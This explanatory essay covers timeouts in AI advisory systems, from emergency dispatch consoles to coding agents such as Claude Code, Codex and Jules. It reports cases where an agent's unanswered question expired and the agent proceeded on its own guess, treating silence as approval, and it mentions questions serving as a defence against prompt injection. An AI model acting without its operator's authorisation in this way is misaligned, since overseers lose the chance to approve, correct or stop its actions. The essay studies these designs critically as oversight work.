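The North American grid standard *TOP-010-1* requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails. The *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), from NERC, which writes these standards, adds that the monitor has to keep working when the alarm software stalls. An AI panel needs the same protection. If the panel's own software times the model, a freeze can also stop the timer, and the dispatcher will see an empty box with no warning that anything is wrong.

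### What to show after a timeout

The console could respond to a timeout in five ways.

| Response | On the dispatch console | Main danger | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | The panel stays blank | It looks like an all-clear | Minor help, such as completing a sentence, where a blank has no meaning |
| Report the timeout | "No answer in time. Call not checked." | Frequent notices become a distraction | Most consoles |
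| Show a partial output | "Address confirmed. Risk not assessed." | The operator overlooks the missing part | Outputs made up of separate findings |
| Use a simpler rule | "Caller said 'knife'. Keyword check only." | The rule misses dangers that the model would catch | A few unmistakable warning signs |
| Hold the operator up | The buttons stay grey until the model answers | Everyone waits, and a broken server stops the work | Rarely, and never in urgent work |

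The console should normally report the timeout, because the message is true and takes a second to read. A centre that uses flags should also show when the model has finished and found nothing, perhaps with a small grey "Checked". Otherwise the dispatcher has to notice that there is no timeout warning before she can trust a blank panel. The drawback is that some dispatchers will take "Checked" to mean "safe".

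The notice also has to say why there is no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested the message "No advice available." on 455 people making eight financial choices each. One group saw the message on two of the choices. Everyone received advice on the last two choices, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

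| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The message made self-rated experts more receptive relative to everyone else, whose receptiveness fell, though not significantly on its own. But the researchers had told participants in advance that this AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, so the message looked like good judgement. A dispatcher who sees the same words after a timeout could reasonably infer that the model had finished assessing the call and had no useful advice. Where one group saw no advice, the other was advised to pick an alternative that was good but often no better than their own choice. Experts may have tired of being contradicted for no benefit, which could also explain their result.

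A partial output is safe if each part makes sense alone. In HL7's example, an insurer's system has time to confirm that a service is covered but not to determine whether it needs approval. It can return the first answer and ask for more information to settle the second. But the console shouldn't cut off a language model mid-sentence, because "Send police" may be the start of "Send police only if he has a weapon".

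If the console falls back on a simpler rule, such as a keyword search, it should label the result as coming from that rule, or the dispatcher will trust it as much as the model's. The rule should be able to raise a warning but never give an all-clear, since a caller can describe a violent man without using any of the listed keywords. It should also run separately from the model, so that one fault doesn't stop both. At FirstEnergy, a backup computer took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

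A console that makes the dispatcher wait for the model does more than advise her. She still makes every choice, but she can't make one until the model responds, so a slow server can block her. A reviewer of an earlier draft of HL7's guide asked what would happen to clinicians if an answer missed the time limit, and whether the wait might tie up their entire system. The current guide lets record systems make clinicians wait for an answer, but requires those systems to provide a way to bypass a check that runs over time.

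### Advice before and after a first choice

A suggestion can shape the dispatcher's choice if it arrives on time, but she has usually decided by the time a late one appears. Experiments on time pressure suggest that people make different mistakes in the two situations.

Rastogi and colleagues' *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) studied advice that is there from the start. The researchers trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, then gave them 36 cases with an AI prediction beside each one. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. In eight cases the researchers had replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. Having less time made participants follow bad advice more often. They rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each extra second raised the rejection rate by an estimated one percentage point or so (95%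 confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). The researchers had also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, when only 58% of the predictions in the test were right, which probably made them trust it too much.

Advice that comes after a first choice seems to have the opposite problem. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023) used this arrangement. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, people were more likely to give up their first choice and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. In both experiments, people in a hurry stayed closer to their starting point, whether that was the AI's answer or their own.

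*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the two arrangements directly. In its second experiment, 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. Some saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien, with 20 seconds to reconsider after late advice. The best medicine scored 100%, a second-best one 50% and a wrong one 0%. The AI on its own scored 70%.

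| AI advice | Average score | Seconds per alien | Followed the AI when it was wrong or second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 44 | |
| Before the choice | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After a first choice | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| A random mix of the three | 73% | 54 | 44% |

The three groups with AI had similar scores, so early advice was better for anyone short of time. It saved 14 seconds per alien compared with late advice, but people deferred more to the AI's mistakes. Without the timer, the groups with AI did not differ significantly in score, speed or deference.

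Late advice can still help some people. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants by how readily they followed bad advice. In the mixed group with a timer, the more deferential half scored 55% on hard puzzles with early advice and 70% with late advice. This analysis was exploratory, and participants had far longer to reconsider than the few seconds a dispatcher has left.

None of these participants were professionals doing their own job, but the trauma specialists whom Mastrianni and colleagues tested were. About a third of the recommendations came after the specialists had already answered, although the system was working as designed. A centre should therefore measure when its dispatchers make up their minds, which may be well before the procedure requires a choice.

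Late advice can also do harm when it agrees with the operator. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of pathologists, describes false confirmation, in which wrong AI output reinforces an expert's wrong opinion. Time pressure appeared to weaken this effect in the experiment, although the researchers had thought it might strengthen it. But people spend less time on advice they agree with, so they have less opportunity to notice a shared mistake.

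### What to do with a late suggestion

A late suggestion can be discarded, shown with a warning that it is out of date, or shown as a second opinion. HL7's guide leaves the choice largely to the makers of record systems. They may abandon a late answer or process it in the background. If they let the clinician carry on working, they should alert her to the information when it arrives, but they may also ignore cards that come after the limit. This flexibility suits insurance, where a clinician can often still change an order after signing it, but a dispatcher's options run out sooner.

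If the reply arrives at second 8, the panel should keep showing that the model gave no answer in time. The dispatcher has two seconds left, which is long enough to copy "Send police" but too short to check it, and the results from Rastogi and colleagues suggest that with so little time she would be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. A late suggestion could also move the buttons just as she reaches for one.

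A reply at second 12 comes after the dispatcher has sent an ambulance, but it may still help her decide whether to add a police car. She can do that until the crew arrives, so their arrival becomes the suggestion's new deadline, perhaps several minutes away. The panel could show "Late suggestion: consider adding police. Based on the call up to 14:02:30." She can then see how old the information is and what she can still do. If the crew has already arrived, the console should only log the reply.

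If the model's late reply agrees with what the dispatcher did, there is little reason to interrupt her with it. But if the console shows late replies only when they disagree, dispatchers may learn to take the absence of one as approval. Leaving "No answer in time" on the screen avoids most of this problem, since it remains true whatever the model sent afterwards.

The log should record when each suggestion appeared on the screen as well as when the model produced it. Otherwise, an inquiry might find "Send police" in the log and conclude that the dispatcher had ignored advice she never saw.

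### Five states for a suggestion

Designers can avoid most of these ambiguities by giving every suggestion one of five states and showing the dispatcher which one applies.

| State | When it applies | What the panel shows | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The model has the transcript and the deadline has not passed | "Checking call" | Available or unavailable |
| Available | The reply reached the screen in time | "Consider police: caller reports shouting" | Expired or withdrawn |
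| Unavailable | Seven seconds have passed, or the model returned an error | "No answer in time. Call not checked." | Waiting, if the software sends a new request |
| Expired | The dispatcher has made her choice, or the caller has added something important | The suggestion in grey, with the time of the transcript | Waiting, if the software sends a new request |
| Withdrawn | The system has found a fault in the suggestion | The suggestion crossed out, with the reason | Waiting, if the software sends a new request |

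The dispatcher can press any of her buttons in every state, and no change of state sends a vehicle, so the console stays in advisory mode. A timer that acts when the operator stays silent would need different rules.

An unavailable suggestion stays unavailable, even if the model's reply arrives a moment later. If the late reply is relevant to a new decision, such as whether to add police, the panel treats it as a new suggestion with its own deadline.

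A suggestion that arrives on time can still go out of date. If the caller mentions the medical bracelet at second 36, the suggestion "Send police" doesn't take it into account, and there is no time to request another before second 40. The panel should mark the suggestion as out of date and let the dispatcher act on what she has just heard.

The panel should withdraw a suggestion only if it was a mistake, such as one based on another caller's transcript. It should show the dispatcher that the suggestion has been withdrawn, not just delete it, because she may already have sent a police car in response and need to decide whether to call it back.

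### Repeated timeouts and working without advice

One timeout is usually bad luck, but several in a row suggest a fault. If 3% of calls time out independently of one another, the chance that any given three consecutive calls all time out is about 1 in 37,000, so this would happen about once in 90 shifts of 400 calls. After three in a row, it is reasonable to assume that something has broken. The console should then replace the individual notices with a single message for everyone, such as "AI suggestions off since 14:20", so that dispatchers stop checking the panel for suggestions.

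The software can meanwhile keep sending test requests to the model and restore the panel once several replies arrive on time. Someone should also confirm that suggestions are appearing on the dispatchers' screens. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main machine at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but they didn't check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

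Uptime figures are a poor guide to how often operators will have to work without a suggestion. HL7 asks insurers to aim for 99.9% availability. At that level, a dispatch centre that takes 400 calls in a shift would go without suggestions on an average of 0.4 of them. But a server can meet that target while answering 10% of requests late, which would leave operators without a timely suggestion on 40 calls.

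It is less certain whether operators can still do the job without advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people solved puzzles about choosing a medicine under time pressure. Those who received advice on only some puzzles scored higher on the puzzles without it than people who never received advice. This is mildly reassuring, but the session lasted only 20 minutes, and the AI's explanations may have taught people how to solve the puzzles. A missing recommendation also gave them no hint about which medicine was right. But in Skitka's flight experiment, students could take the aid's silence to mean that nothing had happened, and they missed far more events than students who never had an aid.

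The students were probably inattentive, since a single session is too short to lose a skill. A clear notice can help with inattention by prompting the dispatcher to look for herself, but it can't restore a skill she has lost after years of following the panel. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether dispatchers lose skills this way.

A centre can look for such a loss by scheduling regular periods without the panel and comparing the results with those from before it was installed. Real timeouts are a poor test because they may cluster in the busiest hours, when dispatchers would make more mistakes anyway. Planned periods also let newer staff, who may never have worked without suggestions, practise before an outage.

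The same clustering affects how many staff the centre needs. If the centre has cut the number of dispatchers because the panel saves time, an outage on a busy night will leave too few people to handle the calls, however skilled they are. The centre needs enough staff on duty or on call to run the shift without the panel.

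## What silence from the operator should mean

Operators miss deadlines too. A dispatcher may not answer the console's question because she is busy with the caller. An answer timer limits how long the system waits, but what should happen when the time runs out depends on why she hasn't answered, and the console usually can't tell. If it shows "Police car ready. Approve?" and she doesn't respond, her silence could mean three things.

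| Reading | What the system does | When the reading is reasonable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: she doesn't want the car | Drops the proposal | The proposal is minor, or she can easily make the choice later | She wanted the car and nobody sends it |
| Assent: she is content for it to go | Sends the car | She knows about the question and the timer, and has had time to object | The car leaves although nobody chose to send it |
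| Absence: she hasn't dealt with the question | Leaves the case as it is, and perhaps asks someone else | Nobody knows why she is silent | The work stops |

Horvitz's LookOut treated silence as refusal, which did little harm because the user could still open the calendar himself.

Reading silence as absence is safest because it assumes the least. To count silence as assent, a designer has to be confident that the operator noticed the question, knew that saying nothing would mean yes, and had a fair chance to object. The chair of a meeting who asks "Any objections?" can usually rely on all three, but a designer can't infer them from an idle keyboard.

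### Management by consent and by exception

Under management by consent, a machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees, so silence stops the action. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the operator steps in, so silence lets the action go ahead.

Consent protects people less than it seems to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so didn't stop the automation, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback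 from the systems and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do next. If pilots can agree to an action without understanding it, an operator's silence is even weaker evidence that she understands and accepts one.

Management by exception began as advice to factory managers. In 1911, Frederick Taylor recommended that they read only summaries in which an assistant had pointed out unusually good and bad results. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examined a plan to apply the idea to air traffic control, in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Dekker and Woods asked working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers to resolve simulated incidents under the proposed rules.

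The controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, which also added to their workload, but stepping in late meant taking over a situation that might be getting worse. Software that flags exceptions didn't solve the problem, because designers typically set its threshold too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also recall a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure whether stepping in would interfere with the machine's own corrections and frequently let faults grow. Their silence came from uncertainty, so it would have been a mistake to read it as approval.

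Earlier research on teams of drones also favours consent. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, cite a finding that performance improved most when the drones asked for consent. They suggest that operators doing everything by hand had no relief from their workload, while those who could only override the machine lost track of events. Readers should check what such papers mean by "veto". In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment, the drone classified a target first and the operator could change the classification afterwards, with no countdown.

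### Why an answer timer can end advisory mode

If a panel shows "Suggestion: send police" and the system sends a car after 15 seconds without a response, it has acted without the operator and is no longer advisory, even though the message is labelled a suggestion. A timer that only closes the panel or alerts a supervisor leaves the system advisory, because a person still has to choose what happens to the case.

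Being able to cancel gives the operator the final say only when she has time to look at the panel. In a dispatch centre, she most needs that control when she is too busy to look.

The reply is stronger if the operator switched on the timer herself. She has given a standing instruction, much as a credit committee does when it adopts a score, and she can reasonably answer for it. The system still acts automatically in each case, but she has authorised it to do so and needs to know which actions her instruction covers.

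### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool lets the agent pause during a task and ask the user to choose between options. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, which draws on the developer Olaf Alders's analysis of the program's code, describes a timer later added to the tool. In version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July 2026, a question expired after 60 seconds without an answer. The model then received a message that the user might be away and that it should proceed using its "best judgment".

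The countdown was visible only for the last 20 seconds. For the first 40, the question seemed to have no time limit, so users had no reason to think that silence would count as an answer. The designers assumed that users who didn't respond were away, but had the system proceed as if those users had agreed.

The timer didn't apply when the agent asked for permission to use a tool or for approval of a plan, so the headline's "auto-approved actions" is misleading for people who had kept those prompts on. But some teams skip permission prompts or approve commands in advance, including commands that release software to customers. For those teams, the agent might have stopped only when it asked a question.

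None of the 30 entries in the version's release notes mentioned the timer. Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour on GitHub on 2 July, and the report drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. The only way to avoid the timer was an undocumented setting, which a commenter pointed out within an hour.

Anthropic soon reversed the default. According to its release note for version 2.1.200, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) dates to 3 July, question dialogs "no longer auto-continue by default". Users can still choose a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. Tsukuboshi (2026) adds in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a shared project can't impose a timer on everyone working on it.

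Thariq, the developer who made the change, explained it on Hacker News. He had received many complaints that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and colleagues at Anthropic had liked the timer. He apologised and accepted that it should have been optional and listed in the release notes. He wrote that he hadn't built the question tool as a safety gate, but recognised that it had become one for some users.

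Several users confirmed this. One had built pauses for human input into his workflows. Another described the questions as a last defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. A third had turned to a second monitor to look up the answer in product documentation, and the agent had continued without it by the time he turned back.

Other users defended the timer. Even the user whose critical post started the discussion said he had sometimes left a job to run for hours and returned to find that it had stopped early to ask him something. Another user argued that people should limit what the model can do rather than rely on it to ask before it does something dangerous.

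That is a good argument against using questions as the only safety gate, since the agent may never ask. It doesn't justify removing the pause without notice. Users had seen the agent wait, and some had arranged their work around the pause. Even a pause designed only for convenience can act as a safeguard, depending on what it prevents in practice.

### Unanswered questions in other coding agents

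OpenAI's coding agent Codex also treats permissions and questions differently. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, when a command or file change needs approval, the user's software has to return "accept" or "decline". OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* says that the agent's turn pauses until the response arrives.

In Codex's planning mode, the agent can attach a time limit to a question, and the user's software may settle the question when the limit expires. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, describes questions that Codex answers for itself after 60 seconds. On 31 July 2026, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn this off. Mercer suggests telling Codex not to set a limit and, because that doesn't work for everyone, installing a small script that deletes the limit before the question appears. A user who needs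 a script to make the agent wait has hardly agreed to the timer.

Letting questions expire while approvals wait makes sense only if the questions matter less than the approvals, and often they don't. The answer to "Should I use the test system or the live one?" may matter more than any single command the user approves that day.

A later design avoids much of the problem. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a September test version in which Codex keeps working while a question stays open. The user can answer, postpone or skip it. A new question shows a countdown, which disappears when the user opens the question or starts typing. The countdown is a sensible way to tell an absent user from one who is still thinking. While it waits, the agent has to avoid work that depends on the missing answer.

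Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that Jules, the company's coding agent, will eventually approve its own plan if the user navigates away, so there is "no need to babysit". But a user may leave because she trusts the plan or because her phone rang, and Jules will approve it either way. Automatic approval also removes a valuable check, given that Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands. However, Jules works on a copy of the project, so a bad plan may waste only time.

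In January 2026, Google added a second AI agent to review plans that no person checks. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. A second agent can catch a missing step, but it can't supply a preference the user never stated.

Other tools also put time limits on questions. In June 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor complained in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that its agent skipped questions after a timeout, and asked for a way to change or disable the limit. In the agent platform OpenClaw, each question can have its own timeout, and the surrounding tool call expires 30 seconds after that.

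Claude Code also has an option that treats silence as refusal. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for permission and lets the agent carry on. A long job can then continue overnight, although it may finish with some steps undone.

### When continuing costs less than waiting

The case for letting an agent continue rests on four premises:

1. The agent can do nothing useful until someone answers.
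2. An operator who hasn't answered within the limit will be away for some time.
3. The agent will probably guess correctly.
4. The operator can cheaply correct a wrong guess.

If these are true, continuing saves time on average. More exactly, it is better than waiting only if:

*p* × *C* < *W*

Here *p* is the probability of a wrong guess, *C* is the cost of repairing it, and *W* is the cost of waiting for an answer. The figures below are invented.

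| Situation | Chance of a wrong guess | Repair | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator away, modest repair | 10% | 240 minutes | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | Continue |
| Operator away, major repair | 10% | 3,000 minutes | 300 minutes | 30 minutes | Wait |
| Operator away, agent guessing blindly between two options | 50% | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | Wait |
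| Operator about to answer | 10% | 240 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes | Wait |

With a 10% chance of error and a 30-minute wait, continuing is worthwhile only if repairing the error would take less than 300 minutes. An agent's wrong choice of web page layout can be fixed well within that time, but customer records it overwrites may take far longer to restore.

The agent often has other work it could do, as the newer version of Codex shows. If it can spend 20 of the 30 minutes on something the answer won't affect, it loses only ten minutes by waiting. It should then wait, because the expected time lost to the 240-minute repair is still 24 minutes.

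A minute of silence is also poor evidence of a long absence. Suppose some silent operators will be away for another 30 minutes and the rest will answer within two minutes. Continuing is better on average only if more than about 79% of the silent operators are in the first group. A timer that restarts whenever the operator types or scrolls would separate the two groups better, though it would still mistake someone reading a document on another screen for an absent operator.

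General accuracy is the wrong measure of the agent's guesses, though they may be good, as one user in the Hacker News discussion argued. An agent tends to ask when its instructions leave something open, so it will probably be wrong more often on those points than on the rest of the job. Errors also accumulate over a long session. Five guesses, each with an independent 10% chance of error, carry a 41% chance of at least one mistake.

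A mistake becomes harder to correct as the agent builds on it, and the operator has to notice it first. Users in the discussion disagreed about how much work they could recover. One warned that edits to unsaved work might be lost, while another had once rebuilt a deleted project from the agent's chat history. Recovering files doesn't help if the agent has changed a remote server or sent an email. The calculation also counts all minutes equally, although most engineers would rather have an agent idle for half an hour than spend half an hour repairing its work.

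The argument therefore works when an engineer leaves an agent to build a prototype overnight on a disposable copy, but not when an agent has access to a live service, even if both agents ask the same number of questions.

### Half-finished answers, several agents and emergencies

In version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, if a user started to answer a question and then stopped, the timer submitted whatever they had entered and the model guessed the rest. Suppose an agent asks which database to change and whether to keep the old data. The engineer selects the live database, then goes to check that a backup exists. If the timer expires, the agent has her permission to change the live data and guesses whether to keep the old data, which she was still deciding. A half-finished answer shows that the operator was present and thinking, so it should stop the timer, and the console should save it as a draft.

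The current optional timer has a milder form of this problem. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), it submits the option selected when time runs out, or no option if none is selected, even if another is marked "Recommended". An option may be selected only because the user was interrupted while moving through the list.

Suppose an engineer directs five agents, and all five ask her a question at the same moment. Each question expires after 60 seconds, and she needs 40 seconds to read and answer one. She finishes the first in time, but the second would take her until second 80. If opening a question stops its timer, she can answer the second too, but the agents still answer the other three for themselves. Those three expire because she is busy with the others, so her silence doesn't show what she would have chosen. She needs 200 seconds for all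 five, so a limit that is ample for one agent can be far too short for a group. A shared queue could start each timer only when she reaches that question.

If the model suspects a cardiac arrest and the dispatcher doesn't respond, the patient could die while the system waits. Sending an ambulance automatically after 20 seconds could save some of these patients, but a dispatcher who is listening to the caller may be silent because she has already judged the alert to be wrong. Most of the alerts in the Copenhagen trial were false. If dispatchers had stayed silent on all the false ones, a rule that sent an ambulance on silence would have sent many unneeded ambulances for each missed arrest it caught. That ratio would have been worse than the ratio of false to real alerts overall, because the dispatchers had already recognised most of the real arrests.

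A city might still accept that drawback, but a better first step is to pass the alert to a second dispatcher who can listen to the call. This should happen within seconds, because the controllers Dekker and Woods tested found it hard to take over late. Automatic dispatch makes most sense when no dispatcher is available. The people responsible for the service would have to authorise it in advance and call it automatic dispatch, and they should never let a timer cancel an ambulance.

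### Requirements for an answer timer

A countdown should be visible from the first second and show what will happen at zero, as in "Sending police in 15 seconds". Any sign that the operator is dealing with the question should stop it. Its length should be based on measurements of how long operators take to answer on a busy shift, including the time to look something up. The countdown should be off until someone responsible for the work turns it on, and a vendor that changes the default should tell users before the change takes effect.

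When a question times out, what happens next should depend on the question's purpose. One user in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that Claude Code's tool covered authorisation, missing information and preferences, and that these shouldn't share one timeout policy.

| What the agent needs | Example | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | "Delete the old customer records?" | Leave them alone and do other work |
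| Missing information | "Which customer reported the fault?" | Keep the question open and ask a colleague who might know |
| A preference | "Put the menu on the left or the top?" | Choose one if the operator has allowed it, and list the choice for her to review |

An agent should wait for the operator's answer, even on a matter of preference, if she can't easily reverse the result. Before it continues on a guess, it should save a copy of the work so that she can return to that point. It should also keep later work that depends on the guess separate where it can, so that there is less to repair if the guess is wrong.

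If the question can't wait, the system should try another person before it acts. That person needs to see the original question, the time remaining and anything the first operator had begun to enter. The console should keep trying until someone confirms that they have taken over, because a message to an unattended inbox doesn't count as escalation.

When a question times out, the log should record "no answer after 60 seconds", never "approved". It should also show whether the question was visible on the operator's screen, what the countdown said and what the system did next. An organisation can use these records to judge whether its timer is still worth having. If operators later reverse 30% of the choices the agent made after a timeout, the agent's chance of guessing wrong is at least 30%.
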